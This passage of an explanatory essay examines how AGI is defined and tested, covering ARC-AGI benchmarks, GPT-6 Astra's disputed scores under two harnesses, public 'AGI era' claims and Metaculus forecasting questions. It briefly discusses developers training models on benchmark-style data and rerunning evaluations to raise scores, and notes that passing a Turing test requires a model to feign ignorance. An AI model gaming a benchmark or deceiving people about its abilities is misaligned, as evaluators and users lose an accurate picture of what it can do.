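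They in turn accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. But Google DeepMind used nearly the same definition as the Comment in 2025, when it described AGI as at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so the Comment's definition isn't unusually weak. The history in the reply is also selective. Gubrud's 1997 definition already included doing people's jobs, so economic definitions aren't a recent corruption. Legg and Hutter's formula supports the demand for competence in new environments, but not the complaint about judging by behaviour, because the formula counts only rewards.

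The accusation is stronger against how Chen and colleagues apply their definition. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it anthropocentric to demand abilities that involve the body. One could similarly object that the chess-master comparison excludes picking up a new skill from a few examples, a cognitive task that humans do all the time. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Comment, criticises a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and suggests that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

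### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute offered a more innocent explanation in June 2026. He compared approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that becomes more ambiguous as you get close. A driver leaving New York can simply head for "the Bay Area", because San Francisco and San Jose are only about 50 miles apart and the route to both is the same for most of the journey. Near the end, the driver has to know which city to go to, and then which street.

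This explains why "AGI" could be useful for decades without a precise definition and then start causing arguments. In 2007, every definition described something far more general than a chess program. A passage quoted in *Summits and Goalposts* places the best current systems inside a "fuzzy conceptual cloud", because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Someone might also add new conditions later without being dishonest, because they may never have needed to state them before.

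The comparison doesn't establish which address is the right one, so it can't settle a bet made years ago on "the Bay Area". It may also make the remaining disagreement look smaller than it is. A driver in San Jose knows that San Francisco is about an hour away, but a system that meets a definition of AGI based on answering questions may be very far from meeting one based on running a business or repairing a boiler, and progress towards one needn't be progress towards the other.

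### Does "human-level" refer to anything fixed?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a preprint from January, goes beyond saying that the destination is ambiguous and argues that claims about AGI are undefined unless they come with much more detail. "Human-level" can't supply that detail, he says, because humans differ in culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks, a way of combining the results or a limit on resources. Humans aren't general in any formal sense either, since they are adapted to a narrow range of tasks. Majumdar therefore writes the claim that a system is AGI as

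$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of possible tasks, $\mu$ is a distribution that gives each task its probability of coming up, $\Pi$ is the measure of performance and $B$ is the budget of computing, time, tools and other resources. Nine conditions, including breadth, adaptivity and robustness, then have to hold for that particular combination.

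Majumdar is right that "human-level" is incomplete on its own, but combining the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose with a fixed list of tasks would give it a reference point. That reference point is chosen rather than discovered, as is the zero on the Celsius scale.

Not every claim about AGI needs to specify a distribution of tasks. "A pocket calculator isn't AGI" is true under every distribution that anyone would seriously propose. Majumdar's first theorem is meant to show that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. His proof uses one distribution containing only a single task that the system does well, and another containing only a single task that it does worse. Nobody would call either of these a test of generality. To show that the choice of distribution matters in practice, he would need two reasonable distributions that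 lead to different verdicts, as in the example of Ruth and Omar.

His second theorem is about fragility. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system stop being AGI, but his own proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. The exact size is easy to work out. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail on a share $\delta$ of tasks and it currently fails on a share $f$. If someone replaces a share $\eta$ of the tasks with one that it always fails, it drops below the standard when

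$$\eta > \frac{\delta - f}{1 - f}$$

If a definition of AGI allows a system to fail 5% of the tasks and a system fails 1%, somebody would have to replace just over 4% of the tasks with ones it fails before it lost its AGI status. Only a system already close to the limit could lose that status through a tiny change, and one would expect such a borderline case to be sensitive to small changes.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Even if the theorem applies, an evaluator may still be able to reach a sound judgement about a particular program, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all of them. For example, programmers can prove that particular programs will stop,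 although no method can decide this for every program. His resource budget weakens the argument further, because with a finite list of tasks and a strict time limit, an evaluator could run the system on every task.

From this he concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" if they don't specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. His argument does support the weaker conclusion that such forecasts are incomplete and that people may fill them in differently. A more complete forecast might say that by 2030 a system will, within a stated budget, outperform the median adult in a representative sample on 95% of a published list of tasks. That forecast can turn out to be wrong.

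## Can a benchmark score settle the matter?

Tying a forecast to a published list of tasks makes the forecast checkable, but someone still has to show that success on those tasks amounts to general intelligence. A driving school might claim that anyone who scores 90% on its written exam can drive. You'd doubt this if the exam asked only about road signs, if the pupil had seen the questions beforehand, or if the school had set the pass mark by testing people who'd never sat in a car. Inferring general intelligence from a benchmark score can go wrong in the same ways. The tasks have to represent general intelligence, the system mustn't have reached its score by a method that wouldn't work elsewhere, and the comparison with humans has to be fair. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what its users claim it measures.

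The ARC-AGI series of benchmarks grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It is a good case to examine because its designers worried about all of this in advance. In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests.

### Three versions in seven years

ARC-AGI-1 consists of small puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules rely only on things that nearly everyone knows, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, which raises the average time a person needs from about 30 seconds to about 300.

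ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use at most six keys and a click. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The figures below come mainly from the paper that introduced the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

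| Version | What it asks | Protection against memorisation | How fast AI caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | Every puzzle is different, with few examples and a private test set | About 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024 in competitions; OpenAI's o3 broke through in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several steps or rules combined | As before, with harder combinations | 24% in the competition that ended in November 2025; by spring 2026 ARC Prize believed the leading models had overfitted it |
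| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | Mostly private games, deliberately unlike the public ones | 0.5% at launch, 30.2% in July, then 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the test software |

Competition entries ran on little computing power, so their scores understate what the big companies' models could do. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry cost 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

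The protections in the first two versions stopped a system from memorising answers, but not from practising on a huge supply of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until the practice puzzles cover most of what the private test could contain. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to both versions, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC's colour code. Its training therefore almost certainly included ARC data, although this doesn't show how much that affected its score.

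For version 3, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones cover different mechanics. It also tested the games for novelty, treating two as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. Random button-pressing wasn't supposed to solve any level beyond the easy opening ones more than once in 10,000 tries.

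### What a percentage on ARC-AGI-3 means

A score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a system solved 62.7% of the games. ARC Prize counts how many moves the system needs on each level and compares the count with a human baseline. If people need $h$ moves and the system needs $a$, it earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap for levels on which it is much quicker than people. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A system that matched the human baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40% for that game, while a system that finished all five with twice the moves would score 25%.

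ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the claim is about people collectively. One person playing all 135 games would probably fail some. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

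OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% follows from the scoring rule, which counts failures as zero and squares the penalty for slowness. A system that scores close to 100% has therefore done much better than a typical member of the public. Astra's 62.7% is harder to compare with the human figure because Astra earned it on a private set. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the set it used to test Astra.

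The baseline may also favor machines a little. ARC Prize paid its testers a $5 bonus for every game they finished and nothing extra for finishing in few moves. Some restarted levels to complete them more efficiently, but most had little reason to think for a minute before pressing a key. A model can reason at length between moves without a scoring penalty.

### The "AGI era" claims

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought that in a couple of years people would date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Diario TI's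 *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that the company had built AGI.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". TechSpot noted that Huang had already announced AGI once that year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

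As evidence, Brockman pointed to Astra's skill at operating a computer, which he called particularly important. He also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was now "saturated", meaning that the top score was too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress. ARC Prize had run its own tests of Astra and published two results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best scores were 62.7% with what it calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that handles a model's memory, tools and context during a test.

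The same model, Astra, was tested in two setups. With the Standard harness, it could write itself notes and keep them throughout the game, but its other reasoning disappeared after each move. With the Provider Adapter, its hidden reasoning carried over from one move to the next, and a process called compaction condensed the earlier parts of the game's record when it grew too long.

Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness. At the other five reasoning settings, it scored between 98.0% and 99.9% with the adapter. Its lowest score with the Standard harness was 17.5%, which it got with a little reasoning. Strangely, it did better with none (35.2%). On the games Astra solved under both conditions, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

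ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

### Who built the second harness, and does it count?

According to ARC Prize's testing policy, it runs all ARC-AGI-3 evaluations from its own public code repository, and the Provider Adapter is one of two conditions it may use. The provider designs the memory features that the adapter switches on. So ARC Prize ran the test with its own software, and OpenAI supplied the features for retaining and condensing context. Press accounts differ on who built the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts ARC Prize's "own harness" with OpenAI's. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW acknowledges that any developer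 can call the memory features.

The confusion is understandable because OpenAI had built a similar harness in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, and OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders wanted to know why. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

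ARC Prize had good reason to rule out harnesses for official scores when it launched the benchmark. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on unseen games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained human ideas that suited some games, so a score reached that way is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

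According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain off limits. He accepts general settings that a company developed for other purposes and offers to all its customers, as long as testers report them along with the cost. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair.

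This distinction is sensible, and the Provider Adapter seems to be permitted under it. A human tester doesn't forget her plan every time she presses a key, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under. OpenAI also uses the same kinds of memory in ChatGPT, so 99.9% reasonably describes what customers can get. The Standard score is still the right one for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too. Many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

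OpenAI added to the confusion by changing its ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft that journalists received to 99.99% in the published post. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's adapter result at the maximum reasoning setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the best of the six runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. The choice of run hardly matters for this benchmark, because even the worst adapter run reached 96.7%.

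Astra is efficient in moves, but all its runs so far have been expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps a test run at $10,000, yet the cheapest Astra run in its table cost over $17,000. The 99.9% run works out at about $340 per game, while a human tester cost less than $20.

### Comparing Astra with older tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI research, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades, while warning that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The table shows two of the classic tests and the scores the society cites, the last six of which are OpenAI's own.

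| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's Imitation Game | Hold a conversation like a human | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for through its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very advanced mathematics problems | 97.6% |
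| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do system administration and software engineering through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Answer difficult expert-written questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business processes across several applications | 41.4% |

Several of the other proposals involve physical tasks, including Wozniak's coffee test and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot attends university and earns a degree. To pass Nilsson's Employment Test, a machine must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and Astra's 41.4% success rate on business processes doesn't suggest that it would pass. The society also included a list of ten varied tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count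 success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two.

The society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. It separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. This helps readers avoid mistaking untested abilities for failures. The society also didn't credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims. OpenAI credits the proof to a more capable internal model and says Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

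The society has a stake in this question because its members take many approaches to AGI, and their work would look redundant if people generally believed that one company had already achieved it. The society also took part of its list of tests from a survey presented at its own conference. But the scores come from ARC Prize and OpenAI, so readers can check them without trusting the society.

Forrester, a technology consultancy, looked at much the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Its analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. They conceded that it learns only within a single session and that its collaboration is still unreliable. Someone who gives much weight to lasting learning, as Omar did in the earlier example, would reject the classification because of that limit on learning.

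### How much a saturated benchmark proves

The case for taking Astra's result seriously is strong. ARC Prize designed the test to expose AI models' inability to learn something new without a lot of practice, and in March the best models scored about 0.5%. The foundation expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer moves. It is also a general-purpose model that does legal work and writes software, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. ARC Prize had written that we can declare AGI once an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. If you accept that definition and believe that ARC-AGI-3 measures learning efficiency, Brockman's conclusion nearly follows.

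How far the score should move someone depends on how likely it would have been without the ability. Let $G$ be the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people can. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid G)}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

As an invented example, suppose you gave $G$ a probability of 20% before the launch and would expect such a score 90% of the time if $G$ were true. If you think special training could have produced the same score 30% of the time, the result multiplies your odds by 3 and raises your probability to 43%. If you think special training would have worked only 3% of the time, it multiplies your odds by 30 and raises your probability to 88%. The disagreement is about how likely special training was to produce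 the score.

A special route is less likely because the private games differ from the public ones and ARC Prize requires companies not to keep the data from its tests. But OpenAI had access to the public games for months and studied the benchmark closely in July. It could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games in the same style, which is how ARC Prize thinks its earlier benchmarks lost their value. ARC Prize didn't say in its post on Astra whether this happened. Testing Astra on new games in a format no developer had seen would be a good way to find out.

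Even if $G$ is true of such games, they cover a small part of what people mean by general intelligence. They are deterministic, they have fixed goals, and most people who finish one do so within minutes. Players don't have to persuade a colleague, remember a client's preferences from last month or notice that the task is a mistake. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI". He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Melanie Mitchell, who sits on the panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods, similarly thought the benchmark's earlier versions captured something real about forming rules from a few examples but didn't reflect what people mean by general intelligence.

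One way to check construct validity is to see whether a jump on one test goes with jumps on others. For Astra the results are mixed. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with Sol's 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But both models scored 61 on the broad index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using at launch, and Astra did worse than Sol on a set of economically important tasks. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index the following day, so the tie is weak evidence. Still, if ARC-AGI-3 measured general intelligence, one would expect a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% under identical conditions to come with a clear lead at nearly everything.

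In April, when the best models were still near zero, ARC Prize wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It later refused to call Astra AGI even though Astra succeeded on the benchmark. These positions are consistent because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Someone who fails an eye test shouldn't drive, but passing it doesn't show that they can. The caution also predates Astra. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Chollet described ARC-AGI as "not an acid test for AGI" after o3's success in 2024. The April statement was still overconfident, because Sol's low official score turned out to owe a good deal to a harness that kept erasing its reasoning, and some of the gap in April may have had the same cause.

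ARC Prize aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and humans, and it builds a new benchmark whenever AI closes the gap on the old one. Under this approach, no single score can establish that AI has reached AGI. The evidence would have to be that the designers can't find anything else that ordinary people do easily and machines don't. For its next benchmark, the foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. Hardly any of the people who played its games in San Francisco could do well at either, so depending on how ARC Prize designs the test, it may no longer compare AI with ordinary adults.

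## How do forecasting questions turn AGI into something that can be checked?

Designers can replace a benchmark that stops being useful, but a forecasting question is harder to change once people have made predictions under its wording. Its writer has to choose the tests years ahead and hope that someone will still be able and willing to run them when a candidate for AGI appears.

The best-known forecasting questions about AGI are two on Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts and earn points for accuracy. They are often called the weak and strong AGI questions, and each has attracted nearly 2,000 forecasters.

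### Four tests for "weakly general AI"

The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020. Its original title was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* In that version the author conceded that AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define". He wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and he thought it set a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question, about an adversarial test. Metaculus later changed the name to "weakly general AI" but kept the same four tests, as one can see from a copy credited to Our World in Data, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). To qualify, a system has to be able to do all of the following:

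1. Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset, on which people also score at least 90%.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American university admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT papers. In 2016 the required score was 600.
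4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve through common sense. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too big", "it" refers to the jug. If you change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the cupboard.

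The author described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That slightly overstates how easy the SAT task is, since about three quarters of test takers score below the 75th percentile.

One "unified" system has to do everything. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs behind a single interface, but it still allows special training. A developer could further train one large model on Winograd schemas, SAT-style problems and Montezuma's Revenge. That model could talk about what it was doing and might still be hopeless at other tasks. The main protection against this is the Turing test, because a judge can bring up any subject.

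### The contest that ended

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition for the most humanlike chatbot. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the 2018 format. The final had four judges, four chatbots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with one chatbot and one human for 25 minutes, then had to tell them apart. To win silver, a chatbot had to fool half the judges. No chatbot came close in 2018. The organisers held the contest for the last time in 2019, without judges.

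Another Metaculus question asked when a program would win the contest's silver medal. It opened on 24 September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" on 27 October, after five people had made forecasts. The weak AGI question survived because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver. Metaculus's administrators then had to decide what that type was. They noticed that Loebner judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the test should be adversarial and have reasonably well-informed judges.

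This interpretation makes the clause much harder to satisfy than a casual reader might expect, because a judge who knows how chatbots fail can keep returning to any weakness she finds. The LessWrong post, written around the time of GPT-4, estimates that even an unpractised judge could usually identify a chatbot within two minutes. In a Loebner final, experts questioned each chatbot for 100 minutes.

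The administrators' reading still leaves the word "reliably" undefined. Suppose a chatbot imitates people so well that each of the four judges can only guess. Its chance of fooling at least two of them is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 4}{2^4} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 69\%$$

because, of the 16 equally likely combinations of right and wrong guesses, one has no judge fooled and four have exactly one fooled. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the silver medal nearly a third of the time. If "reliably" meant winning three contests in a row, it would succeed only about a third of the time.

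Passing also requires a system to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that someone who instantly gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human. Commercial chatbots are also easy to spot because they politely refuse certain requests in a way that few people would. A company could train a model to feign ignorance and drop the politeness, but most of its customers would want the opposite.

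### Tests that nobody can check or wants to run

The limit on SAT papers was meant to stop a system from memorising the answers, but outsiders can't count the papers in a model's training data because AI companies use enormous collections of text and seldom publish the contents. Even the company might struggle to count them, because practice books and websites repeat old questions with small changes. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of ideas for forecasting questions, raises the same concern about benchmarks generally. If the questions or close variants were in GPT-4's training data, its scores wouldn't meaningfully measure its intelligence.

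Some later quotations of the weak question omit the limit, so Metaculus seems to have dropped it. Without the limit, anyone with the exam pages and a marking scheme can check the clause, but a system that has memorised dozens of exam papers can pass.

Metaculus ran a separate question on this ability, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT exam by 2025?* By December 2024, 394 people had made forecasts and the question had closed, but it had not yet been resolved.

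The Atari clause has the opposite problem. It would be fairly easy to check, but AI companies have little reason to spend time on it, because good results on a game from 1984 wouldn't help them sell the software, legal research or spreadsheet help their customers want. If no one runs the test, the question can stay open long after a system could pass it. The clause also limits how long a system may play but not what it may read, so a model that had studied maps and walkthroughs of all 24 rooms would apparently qualify.

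GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it more plausible that a current model could learn Montezuma's Revenge. They don't prove it, because the ARC games pause while the player thinks, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to time jumps while enemies and obstacles move.

### Has AI met three of the four conditions?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies AI, claimed on X in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. In March he noted that Metaculus forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

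His list shows how much had changed since 2020, but it doesn't show that one system had met three conditions. He named three different models, and the question requires a unified one. This may be the easiest objection to overcome, since a newer model could probably do everything the older ones did, though somebody would still have to test it.

The Turing test claim is weaker. GPT-4.5 usually passed as human in the San Diego experiment mentioned earlier, but those conversations lasted five minutes, not 25. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* explains that the model also had a "persona prompt", an instruction to play a particular kind of person. The model succeeded at imitation, but this wasn't the kind of test that Metaculus's administrators had described. We also can't tell from GPT-4's exam score how many SAT papers the model had seen. The Winograd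 clause requires 90% on a robust set of schemas, so a good result on an easier or leaked set wouldn't be enough.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, had already disagreed about which of the same four written conditions AI had met. In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader claimed that AI had met everything except the Turing test and unification. Another replied that no system had solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard. Mollick counted the Turing test as passed and the game as outstanding.

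Neither Metaculus question had resolved by October 2026, according to Metaculus' list of AGI questions. Forecasters gave the weak question about a 25% chance of resolving to 23 September 2026 or earlier. It can resolve to a past date because it uses the day on which developers first publicly described the successful system, even if everyone agrees only later that the system qualifies. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing model would eventually count, and others may not have updated their predictions.

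### A model Ferrari and two hours of questions

The strong question also requires one unified system to pass four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the question's text. The tests need only be "completable by at least some humans", so the system is no longer compared with a typical graduate.

| Test | Pass mark | What a judge still has to decide |
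|---|---|---|
| A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | One success | Whether the test was well designed, and what share of the judges the system had to fool |
| Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | One success | Whether the assembly was satisfactory, or another task was equivalent |
| Multiple-choice questions from many fields of expertise | 90% on average | Very little |
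| Interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS | 90% | Very little |

In the Turing test, the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to try to expose the machine. The system may use suitable robotic equipment for the Ferrari. For the programming problems, only its first answer counts, so it can't submit the best of several attempts. Dan Hendrycks, whose definition of AGI appears earlier, led the development of both the multiple-choice test, MMLU, and APPS.

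The two clauses with exact pass marks are the furthest from everyday ideas of general intelligence. A system could score 95% on both and still be unable to hold a sensible two-hour conversation. The Turing test covers far more, but it depends on the organisers' choices and on Metaculus's administrators. Matthew Barnett defined the test more precisely in a separate Metaculus question, where the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, at least half the judges would have to rate the AI above one or more of them. Barnett also requires the judges and human participants to be experts on how AI systems fail. Even so, the administrators decide whether the test was well designed.

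Because of the model car requirement, a system that could do every job people do from a laptop would still fail the strong question if nobody had connected it to a capable robot. That's reasonable if AGI includes physical work, but if the term covers only mental abilities, the question could resolve years too late.

The wording has also changed. The mirror on Manifold has an older version of the knowledge clause, which required at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. By March 2026 the 75% minimum had been removed, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system that averaged 91% but scored 70% in one subject would fail under the old wording and pass under the new one. Forecasters who had chosen a late date because of the 75% minimum were now predicting when AI would pass an easier test. Metaculus also has a separate question about the multiple-choice test,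 *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise (MMLU)?* (2020), which was still open in November 2025.

### Three routes to a resolution

The strong question can resolve in any of three ways, whichever comes first:

- someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria;
- the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them;
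- a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts, whom he chooses in good faith, decides by majority vote.

A demonstration gives the strongest evidence, but somebody has to organise it. The organiser would need a robot, a team of Turing test judges and scores on two benchmarks that developers may no longer report. A company that expects to pass has little to gain beyond resolving a Metaculus question. Forecasters who rely on a demonstration therefore have to predict whether anyone will organise one, as well as what AI will be able to do.

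Accepting a developer's statement takes much less work than running the tests, and it also covers cases where a company could pass the tests but doesn't want to run them. It risks favouring companies that are willing to make bold claims, but the wording limits this risk by requiring the developers to claim that the system meets these particular criteria. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" wouldn't qualify, since he didn't mention any criteria and Nvidia didn't develop Astra. Greg Brockman works for Astra's developer, but when he said he personally thought "we're there", he didn't address the criterion about model cars. Someone still has to judge whether a statement is "credible", and the rules don't appoint anyone to do so.

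The committee can act when nobody has run the tests and no company has made a claim. It can also overlook a technicality, such as a system having passed a different but equally difficult programming test. However, forecasters have to guess how three people will interpret the rules. The author has the most influence because he has a vote and picks the other two voters. If each expert is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the other, the chance that the committee says yes is 75% when the author votes yes and 25% when he votes no, because both experts have to disagree with him to outvote him. Choosing experts who share his idea of AGI, even in good faith, would increase his influence further.

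The weak question also allows a demonstration or a developer's statement, but the committee steps in only "in case of contention". Contention seems likely, because the criteria leave "reliably" undefined and include an old Atari game.

### Letting someone else decide

Other question writers have tried to avoid detailed tests. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 linked to the Metaculus question but would resolve YES only if industry experts agreed that AI had reached that level. A trader called BrandonNorman refused to bet because he thought industry experts would exaggerate what their products could do. He compared relying on them to "asking the car salesmen how good the car is" and wanted a scientific test instead, such as a Turing test. Another trader, ProjectVictory, replied that ChatGPT had already passed some versions of the Turing test.

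Earlier in the comments, a trader had asked whether the market could resolve YES if experts thought a system would pass the Loebner test but nobody had tried it. The market's creator, VictorLi, replied that he would resolve it YES if he believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He admitted that this majority was "a vague measure" and planned to rely on common sense. His answer put his own belief and expert agreement ahead of the written tests, which led to a further question about what would happen if a system clearly couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge. VictorLi also said he basically expected there to be weak AGI but was betting NO because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. His bet made sense under his own rules, and it shows that the market's price was partly a forecast of experts' opinions.

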